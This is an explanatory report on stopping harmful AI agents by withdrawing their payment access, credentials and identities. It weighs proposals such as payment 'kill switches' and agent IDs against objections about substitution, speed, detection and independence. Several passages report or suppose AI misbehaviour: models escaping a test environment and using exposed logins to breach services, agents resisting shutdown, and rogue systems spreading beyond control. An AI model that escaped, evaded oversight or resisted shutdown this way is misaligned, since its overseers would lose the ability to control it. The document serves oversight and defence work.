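# Stopping harmful AI agents by cutting off their payments, credentials and identities

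## What an AI agent needs in order to act, and who can withdraw it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions through tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can send an email, book a lorry and pay an invoice. To do this, it needs accounts, cards, passwords and keys. Other parties, such as banks, mail providers and software companies, issue nearly all of these and can usually withdraw them, as banks and security teams have long done with fraudsters' accounts and stolen passwords. Withdrawing them might also stop a harmful agent, meaning one whose continued action is causing or about to cause serious harm, whatever its goal or its operator's intentions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and would have to answer for it.

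Whether the step can work depends first on what an agent's access consists of, and on who controls each part of it.

### One agent, one order of flour

Suppose a bakery owner tells an agent to reorder flour. The agent reads the bakery's mail to find the mill's latest price list, pays a few pence to an online service for a freight quote, and buys forty sacks with the bakery's card. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online, South (2025) treats an agent as a client application whose requests to a service resemble those of any other program. The existing systems of keys and tokens therefore apply to it.

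Most of that machinery consists of credentials. A credential is data that proves to a service that its holder may act. The issuer hands it out, the holder presents it, and the verifier checks it at the moment of use. For the flour order the parties line up like this:

| What the agent relies on | Issuer | Verifier at the moment of use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI model | Model provider | Model provider, at every request | Model provider |
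| API key for freight quotes | Freight-quote company | The same company | That company, or the bakery through its customer account |
| Access token for the mailbox | Mail provider's authorization server | Mail server | Mail provider, on its own initiative or at the owner's request |
| Refresh token for the mailbox | Mail provider's authorization server | The authorization server only | Mail provider, as above |
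| Card and the bank account behind it | The bakery's bank | The bank, when the mill's payment request reaches it | The bank, sometimes on the order of a court or authority |
| Registered identity | Whoever runs the register | Services that consult the register | The register's administrator |

An API key (API stands for application programming interface, the means by which one program uses another) is a long string that a program sends with each request. Access to a commercial AI model usually requires one too. An API key is the crudest item in the table. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that anyone who has the key can use it, because the service cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder who has copied it. The review rates the revocability of such keys as "manual, irregular". In practice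 a person has to notice the problem, log in and delete the key, and if the bakery's website uses the same key, the website stops working too.

The mailbox works differently, because the owner should not give her password to a program. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out a standard with four roles. The bakery's owner is the resource owner, the mail server is the resource server, the agent is the client, and the mail provider runs an authorization server that issues tokens. The owner signs in to the authorization server and approves a limited request, such as permission to read mail but not send it. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the agent presents to the mail server each time it fetches a message. The owner can later withdraw the agent's access without affecting other applications. If she had shared her password, she could have done this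 only by changing it, which would have locked out every other application that used it.

Access tokens are short-lived, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, specifies that the refresh token goes only to the authorization server, which can revoke it early for any reason. The agent must then request authorization again. The authorization server applies its policies when it creates an access token, but afterwards the mail server may only need to check that the token itself is valid. An access token already in circulation can therefore keep working for a while after the provider orders its revocation, an interval called the residual window.

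*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way for the client to tell the authorization server that it no longer needs a token. This suits an operator who is shutting an agent down in an orderly way, but it is unreliable when the software that must send the message is causing the harm.

Each time the agent uses the card, the mill's payment request travels through the card network to the bakery's bank, which issued the card and approves or declines the payment. The network is a chokepoint, an intermediary that many transactions must pass through and that can refuse them. Before opening an account, and from time to time afterwards, a bank or payment company runs know-your-customer checks to establish who the customer is and, for a business, who owns or controls it. These checks normally let an authority trace a card or bank account to a named person or firm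 that it can question or order to act. But the bank's file describes the bakery and may not record that an agent uses the card. South describes one proposal, KYAPay, that would extend the checks to the agent itself ("Know Your Agent").

Registered identity is the least settled item. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta now sell directories in which an organisation can list its agents much as it lists its employees. Outside such directories, according to South, an agent's identity is often just a client ID, a label assigned at registration, and some services let any program register itself without a link to any accountable person. Many logs also record an agent's actions as if the user had performed them. South recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. These tokens don't identify an agent that works by clicking through web pages in its owner's browser session. The agent appears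 to a shop as the owner, so if the shop ends the session, it shuts out both.

Some workflows and scripts can use tools even though no one in the organisation has registered or owns them. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents. They run on shared keys or on permissions that an employee once granted, and the services they use receive only a generic key. An administrator who wants to stop one has no register entry to delete and must find its keys one by one.

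### What no issuer can withdraw

Some of the things an agent can use have no issuer, and the clearest example is a private key that the agent itself holds. A private key is a secret number with a public counterpart. The holder signs a message with the secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The holder can generate the pair on an ordinary computer without asking anybody. In a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, the network accepts a payment if the signature is valid, and no bank can cancel the key. Identity can work the same way. In the "sovereign and portable" model, one of those South lists for agent identity, each agent manages its own keys and uses them to prove its identity directly to other agents.

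An AI model that runs on the operator's own computer also belongs in this category. A provider can close an account with its service, but it cannot recall a model file that someone has already downloaded.

Verifiers can still refuse an agent with such a key, because the key works only where a verifier accepts it. The mill and the freight company can each refuse a particular key. But each verifier has to learn of the problem and decide for itself, whereas an issuer can withdraw a token once for every service that checks with the issuer.

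Permissions can be harder to withdraw once an agent delegates them. Suppose the bakery's agent starts a second agent to compare freight offers and gives it some of its own permissions. Authority now passes from the owner through the agent to the sub-agent, which is called a delegation chain. Some token formats let the holder make a narrower copy of a token without contacting the issuer. This is quick and normally good security practice, since the sub-agent receives less power than its parent, but the issuer may not know that the copy exists. South calls revocation in such architectures a "largely unsolved" problem, because there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation of the first agent's access down the chain.

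### Suspension, revocation, freeze and seizure

Suspension and revocation act on credentials, while freezes and seizures act on property. People use these four words loosely, but the differences matter when an agent is doing damage.

Suspension is reversible. If the mail provider notices at midnight that the bakery's agent is downloading ten years of messages, it can suspend the agent's token and restore it in the morning once the owner explains that she asked for an archive. The digital-identity guidelines of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also allow suspension of authenticators, such as a person's password or security key. The user can reactivate a suspended authenticator by signing in with another valid one and requesting it.

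Revocation is the issuer's declaration that a credential is no longer valid. NIST describes it as removal of the binding between the authenticator and the account. When the freight-quote company revokes the bakery's API key, that key stops working permanently and the bakery needs a new one to continue, but the account behind the key can survive. South therefore separates revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of an agent's identity and everything attached to it, and warns that an identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that revocation does not also erase the records that investigators will need. The two aims are compatible as long as the administrator deletes the permissions and keeps the log.

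A freeze stops assets from moving without changing who owns them. If the bank freezes the bakery's account, the £12,000 in it still belongs to the bakery, but neither the owner nor the agent can spend it. Freezing the account goes further than revoking the card, since money can also leave an open account by bank transfer.

Seizure is the taking of control over an asset, a domain name or a server, usually under a court order. For example, if an agent runs a website that sells nonexistent flour, police with a court order can take over the site's domain name and control what visitors see there. Freezing and seizing have a legal basis that credential measures mostly lack. *FATF Recommendation 4 confiscation and provisional measures*, a page of the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), reproduces the relevant international standard against money laundering. The standard requires that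 authorities be able to freeze and seize criminal property to prevent "any dealing, transfer or disposal" of it, and that they respect the rights of third parties acting in good faith. It covers property used in a crime as well as the proceeds, so it could apply to an agent's working funds.

### Who wants the agent stopped

The same measure can be easy or nearly hopeless depending on the position of the operator.

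In the cooperative-operator case, the operator wants the agent stopped and helps to stop it. For example, the bakery's agent misreads a delivery notice and orders forty sacks every few minutes. The owner calls her bank, deletes the API key and withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox. She may also be able to switch the agent off directly, in which case withdrawal is mainly a backup, for instance against a sub-agent still running on someone else's server.

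In the hostile-operator case, the operator wants the agent to keep running. For example, a fraud gang might run an agent that sends false invoices to small firms and collects the payments. The gang will not help anyone find its accounts, and when a bank closes one, it will try to open another. Issuers and verifiers therefore have to cut the agent off while the operator resists.

In the uncontrolled case, the agent has no controller who could be ordered to stop it. For example, a trading agent might keep running after its operator, a one-man company, has dissolved. Its server rent is paid two years ahead, it holds its own private key, and its trades have begun to defraud other people. An order to the operator would reach nobody, but the hosting company and the exchanges where the agent trades can still act if they learn what is running there.

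### The cut-off delay

Every withdrawal takes time, and an agent can act throughout. The cut-off delay is the time from an agent's first harmful act until it can no longer act through the access in question:

cut-off delay = detection + attribution + decision + propagation

Detection lasts until someone notices the harm. Attribution means establishing which agent and which operator are behind an account or action. Decision lasts until someone with the power to order a cut-off does so. Propagation lasts until the verifiers refuse the agent; for a credential, this is the residual window.

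Here is an invented case. At 09:00 an agent starts to place fraudulent orders with a card. A seller notices at 09:30. By 11:30 the bank has traced the orders to one card and one agent, at 12:30 a manager orders the block, and at 12:40 the card stops working. The delay is 30 + 120 + 60 + 10 = 220 minutes, or 3 hours 40 minutes. Halving each term in turn gives:

| Term | Original length | Delay if this term alone is halved | Time saved |
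|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 min | 205 min | 15 min |
| Attribution | 120 min | 160 min | 60 min |
| Decision | 60 min | 190 min | 30 min |
| Propagation | 10 min | 215 min | 5 min |

Attribution is the delay worth shortening. Making propagation instant would save only 10 of the 220 minutes, although it is the part engineers can most easily improve. If the agent places a £60 order every five minutes, halving the attribution time prevents twelve orders, or £720 of loss, while halving the propagation time prevents one.

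If a cooperative operator recognises her own agent, attribution and the decision might take five minutes each. The total delay then falls to 50 minutes, of which detection takes 30, so an alarm on unusual spending would be the better investment. With a hostile operator, part of the delay starts again with every new account. An agent that uses several kinds of access has a separate delay for each, and it stops altogether only after the longest one.

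Improving the later terms doesn't help if the damage is done before anyone notices. For such cases, South suggests a credential that permits only a fixed number of operations, which limits the loss even when revocation comes late.

The bank could also suspend the card as soon as the pattern looks wrong and trace the operator afterwards. Attribution would then no longer delay the suspension, and the total delay in the invented example would fall from 220 minutes to 100, but the bank would sometimes suspend the wrong customer. NIST accepts the risk of such mistakes for compromised authenticators, judging that failure to invalidate one usually does more harm than invalidating one in error. That judgement concerns one person's password or security key, though, and a mistaken freeze on a bakery's account in the last week of the month can leave its staff without wages.

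## The view that withdrawing money and access can stop an agent

A bank can refuse an agent's next payment without knowing how the agent works or where it runs. Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, bases a general argument on this fact in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog. He proposes that withdrawing an agent's access to payment systems could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". The blog carries the views of individual staff, so the proposal is not Bank policy.

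Denton wants such a switch because he doubts that simpler ones will work. An advanced agent may run across several cloud services and countries, so there may be no single machine to turn off, and he thinks some agents may resist being shut down. Governments have so far focused mainly on the training of AI models, where they can monitor and restrict the supply of advanced chips. Chips suit this purpose because they can be detected, counted and withheld from buyers, and because few firms make them. But restricting chips does little about models that have already been trained. Denton therefore turns to money, which he thinks has the same properties and which agents need while they are acting.

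Denton's argument depends on money greatly increasing what an agent can do. He borrows the word "unhobbling" from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who uses it for improvements that make a trained model more capable without much extra computing power. Giving a model a web browser is one example, and Denton treats access to payments as another. An agent that can pay can hire people for tasks it cannot do itself, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to influence opinion. His one real case is from 2023, when OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The case shows that a small payment can fill a gap in a model's abilities, but not how much harm an agent could still do without money.

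Denton then argues that payments share the useful properties of chips. They are quantifiable, so a bank can set a limit of, say, £50 a day, and detectable, because an intermediary records them. They are also concentrated, since most pass through a small number of card networks, clearing banks and messaging services, and excludable, because those firms can turn a customer away. Laws on money laundering, customer checks and sanctions already require such firms to monitor payments and block some of them, so he would be adapting existing controls.

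The experience of American banks has since given this part of the argument mixed support. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Citi confirmed in October 2026 that it does not let other companies' agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Excluding agents is evidently possible, but some customers had reportedly given agents their usernames and passwords, and a bank may then struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

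Denton finally argues that refusal can be undone, since a bank can restore an account. He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", in which society gives agents access to money in a form it can take back, and relaxes the rules if the fears prove exaggerated.

### Where the idea of a chokepoint comes from

Denton takes the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), whose *Weaponized Interdependence* sets out to explain how some states can use global economic networks to coerce others. It opens with the 2018 US decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran, many of which applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States.

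A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why the ties collect at a few hubs. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A payment service also becomes more useful as more people join it, and the firms in the middle learn faster because they receive more information. Once a hub exists, a rival has to persuade many users to switch together. This is how Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT, the service banks use to send one another payment messages, became so hard to avoid. The firms involved were seeking efficiency and profit and did not intend to build instruments of state power.

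Farrell and Newman describe two advantages that a government can gain from a hub. The panopticon effect is its ability to collect information that passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect is its ability to limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions through which the government can give it orders. The United States and its allies together have the authority and institutions to cut others off from financial messaging. The United States can also make internet hub companies hand over information, but it lacks the institutions to demand that they exclude another state. If the comparison carries over to agents, governments have more control over an agent's payments than over its online accounts, where withdrawal depends more on the companies' own decisions.

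The analogy between sanctioned states and agents is weaker when nobody controls the agent. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Sanctions can succeed because the target's government changes its policy under pressure. A fraud gang running an agent might also give in, but an uncontrolled agent has nobody behind it to bargain with, so a cut-off would have to work solely by denying the agent money and access.

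Farrell and Newman expect hubs to reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, but accept that networks may change over a longer period. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a follow-up to Denton on the same blog, describes agent payments as fragmented. Some identity standards work only with particular card networks, and payment protocols differ between cards and stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. Denton's premise of concentration therefore fits the payment system people use today better than the services now being developed for agents.

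### Five tools and a two-tier system

Denton lists five possible regulations. They would act on different parts of the cut-off delay. The examples below are invented.

| Denton's tool | Example | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of wallets (accounts or software for holding and sending money) that agents control | The bakery registers the account its agent pays from | Attribution: the bank already knows whom to call |
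| Stricter management of APIs | A payment company accepts agents' requests only through one monitored interface | Propagation: there is one place to refuse them |
| Limits on purpose, value or volume | The agent can pay only mills and hauliers, up to £2,000 a week | Loss before anyone notices |
| Flagging and escalation of unusual activity | A second flour order on the same day waits for a person | Detection |
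| Powers to deny service, prepared in advance | Banks have agreed beforehand when they will block an agent | Decision |

Of the five measures, only spending limits work even if everyone responds slowly. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him for confirmation. A $20 limit on the agent's wallet would have stopped that purchase without any investigation. But setting limits may become harder. Munday expects agents to make many small payments, faster than people do, and to retry transactions in unexpected ways. A limit on each payment would then catch little, and regulators would need limits on totals as well. Rules that flag unusual activity would also have to distinguish a harmless retry from the start of a fraud.

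Together the five tools would create a two-tier financial system. People would keep the freedom they now have over their own money, while agents would pay from a ringfenced tier where they would be registered, subject to limits and liable to have payments suddenly refused. Denton suggests that central banks, consumer regulators and industry bodies might divide the powers, or that a new authority might hold them all. The scheme needs a clear border between the tiers, but an agent that logs in with its owner's password is already using the tier meant for people.

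Central bankers also use the term "kill switch" for a trading halt, which stops activity in a market, whereas Denton's switch would refuse a particular payer wherever it tried to spend. In June 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor gave a speech about AI agents in payments and markets (Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*). Computer Weekly reported from the same event that the Bank was exploring kill switches to halt trading if AI models go astray. By late September the governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch too (Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

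Crypto is the obvious objection to this view, since an agent can hold a private key and make payments that no bank processes. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity, such as buying supplies and hiring people, still involves the regulated financial system, "at least at present". He adds that an agent has to convert crypto to spend pounds or dollars, and the exchanges that do this can refuse. He also expects decentralised networks to develop hubs of their own, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The first reply is the most exposed to change, because firms are now building blockchain-based services through which agents can pay directly. Each new seller that accepts such payments reduces an agent's need to convert crypto. Stablecoin issuers would remain a point of control, but only for agents that use stablecoins. Denton himself says that crypto's potential for decentralisation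 should not be dismissed.

### The parallel case from identity

Cutting off a particular agent requires a way to recognise it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would link a unique identifier to information about the instance, such as any earlier incidents and the name of its deployer (the company that runs the system for users).

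They illustrate the benefit with an agent that recommends films and purchases across many websites, then malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. Each forum could revoke the agent's API token, but the agent could move to other services. If the agent presents an ID everywhere, the forums can report the same ID to the deployer, which investigates and shuts the agent down. In a second scenario, a scammer's agent starts several sub-agents to make fraudulent phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, so investigators can follow the delegation chain to its source. IDs would therefore help when revoking a parent agent's access leaves its sub-agents running.

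*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the paper from which Denton draws his regulatory options, treats IDs as one part of a larger scheme. It compares training an AI model to behave well with training drivers, and argues that agents also need the equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras. One of its proposals resembles Denton's two tiers. A service would give agents a separate channel, which it could close if a malicious text spread from agent to agent, without affecting people's access. The paper warns that the channel would be less effective if few agents used it, and that agents might soon learn to use websites made for people. The American banks' trouble with agents that log in as customers is an example of this.

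By 2026 the idea had broad support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on managing the risks of agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes "traceable identity" one of ten principles. It calls for agents to have unique identifiers that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that an agent cannot pass on. This would let others check whom they are dealing with, help investigators trace an action to an agent, and support intervention when an agent malfunctions or causes harm. The support is not fully independent, because the report cites the infrastructure paper and lists Alan Chan as a contributor. It is also support for a goal, and according to a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early in November 2025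 to judge whether such identity schemes would work or be practical at scale.

Outside intervention matters most where no single organisation is in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms, and the open internet. In the first, the organisation can act alone. As agents move from such systems to the open internet, control shifts towards shared rules and public infrastructure, which is where payment networks and identity schemes operate.

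### Stopping an agent and slowing it down

These authors support two different claims. The strong claim is that a cut-off stops the agent. The weak claim is that it adds enough friction to slow or shrink the harm. The difference lies in leakage, the share of money or access that escapes the cut-off. If an agent does harm at a steady rate, then

total harm = h × D + L × h × (T − D)

where h is the harm per hour, D the cut-off delay, T the time the agent would otherwise have run, and L the leakage. The strong claim is that L is close to zero, while the weak claim needs only an L well below one.

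Suppose an agent steals £720 an hour and would run for 24 hours, taking £17,280. A bank cuts it off after 3 hours 40 minutes, by which time it has taken £2,640. If the cut-off works completely, the agent takes nothing more. If a quarter of its activity continues, it takes another £3,660, for a total of £6,300, which is still 64 per cent less than without the cut-off. Even a partial cut-off is therefore very useful against ordinary fraud. But suppose the agent needs £5,000 to pay for one very harmful act. It would have the money after about 7 hours without a cut-off and after about 17 hours with a partial one. The partial cut-off delays the act by about ten hours, which helps only if someone uses that time to intervene.

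Denton makes both claims. He writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" within today's global economic system. Elsewhere in the post he makes a much weaker claim, that enforcement need not be perfect as long as the networks are centralised enough to impose "adequate frictions" on unwanted behaviour. Much of the evidence that would refute the first claim, such as an agent doing serious damage using only free services, would not refute the second. Studies of how banks and payment firms intervene against fraud bear mainly on the weaker claim.

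Farrell and Newman make neither claim about agents. They argue that losing access to a hub can impose substantial costs on a state, but a state could bear those costs and carry on. Munday asks how to design payment systems for agents and takes no position on whether exclusion would stop one.

Researchers who write about agent identity hold a weak version of this view. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues state that IDs cannot wholly prevent undesirable behaviour, because a user can lend an ID or pass on whatever was bought with it. They recommend only limited experiments, and would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. In their scenario, a spamming agent stops only because its deployer switches it off. They leave to future work the case of a user who runs the agent on their own computer, without a deployer. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that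 restricting an agent's interactions limits its potential harm correspondingly. Bengio and colleagues treat identity as a way to support intervention, and list interruptibility, the capacity to halt an agent, as a separate principle.

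## The view that a capable agent will get round the loss of its accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had responded with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, which helps firms monitor their AI agents, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today". He compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

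Rebholz was talking about halting AI models everywhere, which is a much larger undertaking than refusing a payment, but similar doubts apply to Denton's proposal. They rest on four arguments. An agent can replace whatever it loses (substitution). It can finish the harm before anyone decides to act (speed). Someone has to identify the agent before it can be cut off (detection). And an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware may need no outside account at all (independence). Few people make all four arguments, and several who make one still recommend revoking credentials.

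### Substitution

Closing an account doesn't change the agent's abilities or its goal. *License to Kill*, by the market analysts ABI Research, criticises OpenAI on these grounds for revoking its rogue agents' access without containment measures to back this up. Rebholz has related doubts about a universal switch. Because people can choose among a great many models and agents, he regards control as a local problem for each organisation.

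How much substitution weakens a cut-off depends on the cut-off delay, D, and on the time the agent takes to find a replacement, R. An agent that works from one account at a time acts for D, waits for R, and then acts again. Over a long period the share of time in which it can act is

D / (D + R)

This share is the leakage, L, in the earlier formula for total harm, if the agent does harm at a steady rate whenever it has an account. With the invented delay of 220 minutes from the flour example, and with a much shorter one, it comes out as follows:

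| Cut-off delay | Time to find a replacement | Share of time the agent can act |
|---|---|---|
| 220 min | None (a spare is ready) | 100% |
| 220 min | 1 hour | 79% |
| 220 min | 1 day | 13% |
| 30 min | None (a spare is ready) | 100% |
| 30 min | 1 hour | 33% |

If a spare account is always ready, the harm never pauses, however many accounts a bank closes and however quickly it closes them. In the other rows only the ratio of the two times matters, so doubling the time it takes to open a new account helps as much as halving the delay in closing the old one. The formula assumes that this delay stays the same each time, but a bank may recognise a pattern sooner the second time, and a fraudster may learn to hide it better.

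When the operator cooperates, an agent can usually do little to replace the access it loses, because the operator doesn't issue another key. The exception is an agent that has gained access its operator never gave it. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models used exposed logins to get into at least four services, and OpenAI could not have revoked those logins itself.

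A hostile operator replaces an agent's lost accounts for it. A member of a fraud gang can open an account in person, which an agent may find hard to do, and another attempt may cost little. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent kill switches expose a deeper NHI governance gap* mentions a 2026 campaign in which AI agents breached more than 27 retailers for about $25 each. The group, which deals with software's accounts and keys, mentions the campaign only in a brief list entry, so the figure shows at most that costs can be low.

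An uncontrolled agent has no person to pass a bank's identity checks, so it should find a bank account harder to replace than the gang would. But it can make its own private keys, so the objection that it will replace what it loses is stronger against cutting off its crypto than against closing its bank account.

### Speed

If an agent needs ten minutes to copy a firm's customer records, a cut-off after 220 minutes, or even 50, comes too late to stop it. Rebholz expects existing cyber defences to keep working against AI-enabled attacks, but says defenders will face "higher velocity". In *Managing malevolent AI agents*, the professional body ISACA treats this speed as a reason in favour of cut-offs. It argues that since AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses at machine speed, organisations should judge their security by how fast they revoke, replace and contain access.

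Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework from the Transformative Futures Institute, warns that some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions. He considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and separates those in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He sees no use in a response plan for the impossible cases and recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand so that control could be regained. He divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, many agents might interact too quickly for people to supervise, much as trading programs can cause a sudden market crash. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

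Accidents call for circuit breakers, which work automatically, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and which operators can quickly reset. Against an adversary he recommends escalation, a series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He combines both with three classes of severity:

| Class | Scale of the response | Against an accident | Against an adversarial system |
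|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

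Gruetzemacher doesn't mention bank accounts, but suspending one would belong in Class 0. His scheme answers the speed argument when the incident is an accident, since nobody has to make decisions while it is under way. It does less against an adversary, because each escalation needs approval from a higher authority, and a fast opponent can keep acting in the meantime. He allows automatic measures against adversaries only in extreme circumstances, since a false alarm that shut down the power supply would itself be a catastrophe.

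A company can speed up this decision for its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause the activity behind an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent placing one £60 order every five minutes could place six more in that time, worth £360. That loss is tolerable for flour, but half an hour is far too long when customer records are at risk. The rule also depends on a cooperative operator. A bank dealing with a fraud gang's agent, or with one that nobody controls, sees only part of what the agent does and needs grounds to act against a customer.

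### Detection

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells a tool that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and blocks its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, replies that stopping an agent is easy compared with "knowing which one to stop, in time". That requires both detection and attribution, and blocking an agent faster doesn't speed up either.

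Most firms can track people and system logins but cannot say which agent started an action or what privileges it had at the time, according to TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point*. States face a similar problem. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

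Detection is a problem in all three cases, even where the operator has every reason to help. Lieu's office says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but that is the company's own judgement in hindsight. Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its agents missed many of the simulated attacks in the company's own tests.

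A hostile operator makes the search harder on purpose. The mail provider sees the gang's false invoices as ordinary mail, the bank sees ordinary payments, and each victim knows only about its own loss. The trading agent's company has dissolved, so nobody there can raise the alarm, and an investigator who traces the trades to the right account may still find nobody who can explain them.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside his framework and says that a response should work even when detection is poor. He accepts that responders who cannot tell which systems are involved may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Freezing an account is a mild measure because it is selective, but responders lose that advantage when they don't know which account to freeze.

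### Independence

Suppose the fraud gang runs a downloaded model on a computer in its own office, where neither a model provider nor a hosting company can switch it off. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI system depends on to survive: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Money, accounts and credentials are not on the list. He thinks a system needs all five to operate worldwide, but that some of them may be enough for it to survive locally. He also thinks a sophisticated system might spread to consumer devices that authorities cannot easily reach.

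An agent that can run without outside accounts may still need other parties to do harm. The gang's agent can run this way, but it can steal money only if its mail reaches the victims and a bank pays out. An agent meant to damage computers needs fewer such parties, so running without outside accounts protects it better.

A cooperative operator can turn off her own computer. Independence is most useful to a hostile operator, who keeps the machine running. The uncontrolled trading agent still depends on its hosting company, and would be independent only if it had spread beyond any one host. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes, when it has not yet built up spare infrastructure and still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Closing a hosting account could matter a great deal during that period, and very little later.

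Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what happens after that period. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is spreading worldwide and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three responses that the United States could launch alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong pulse. The effect on equipment inside buildings is uncertain, and other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike. Another option is to shut down the internet by disrupting its routing or addressing systems or disconnecting the main exchange points, but the internet has too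 many alternative paths for this to work fully. The last option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer finds these tools more promising but speculative, and they might also escape control. He concludes that existing technical tools "may not offer effective solutions".

The RAND paper's discussion of nuclear explosions doesn't support the conclusion that freezing an account is hopeless. Vermeer deliberately left out nontechnical measures and more local ones, such as cutting power to data centres, but he calls them "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. Where responders can identify specific targets, he expects options with less collateral damage to work better than the pulse. He doesn't discuss accounts or payments. His scenario begins after milder measures have failed or come too late, so it cannot show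 whether they would have worked earlier. His advice to coordinate before a crisis, so that local and national authorities can respond quickly, resembles Denton's proposal to prepare powers to deny service before they are needed.

Both papers reason from assumed scenarios and report no experiments. They are also not independent, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it in his own.

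Some proposals would make agents less independent by requiring their hardware to have a licence that an issuer could withdraw. Axios describes a 2024 plan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop a machine even in a gang's own office. But countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate, and the plan would not affect computers already in use.

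### What imperfect friction can answer

Denton's claim that enforcement need not be perfect is a good answer to substitution when the operator is after money. Let h now be the agent's takings per hour and c the cost of replacing an account. The fraud pays only while

h × D > c

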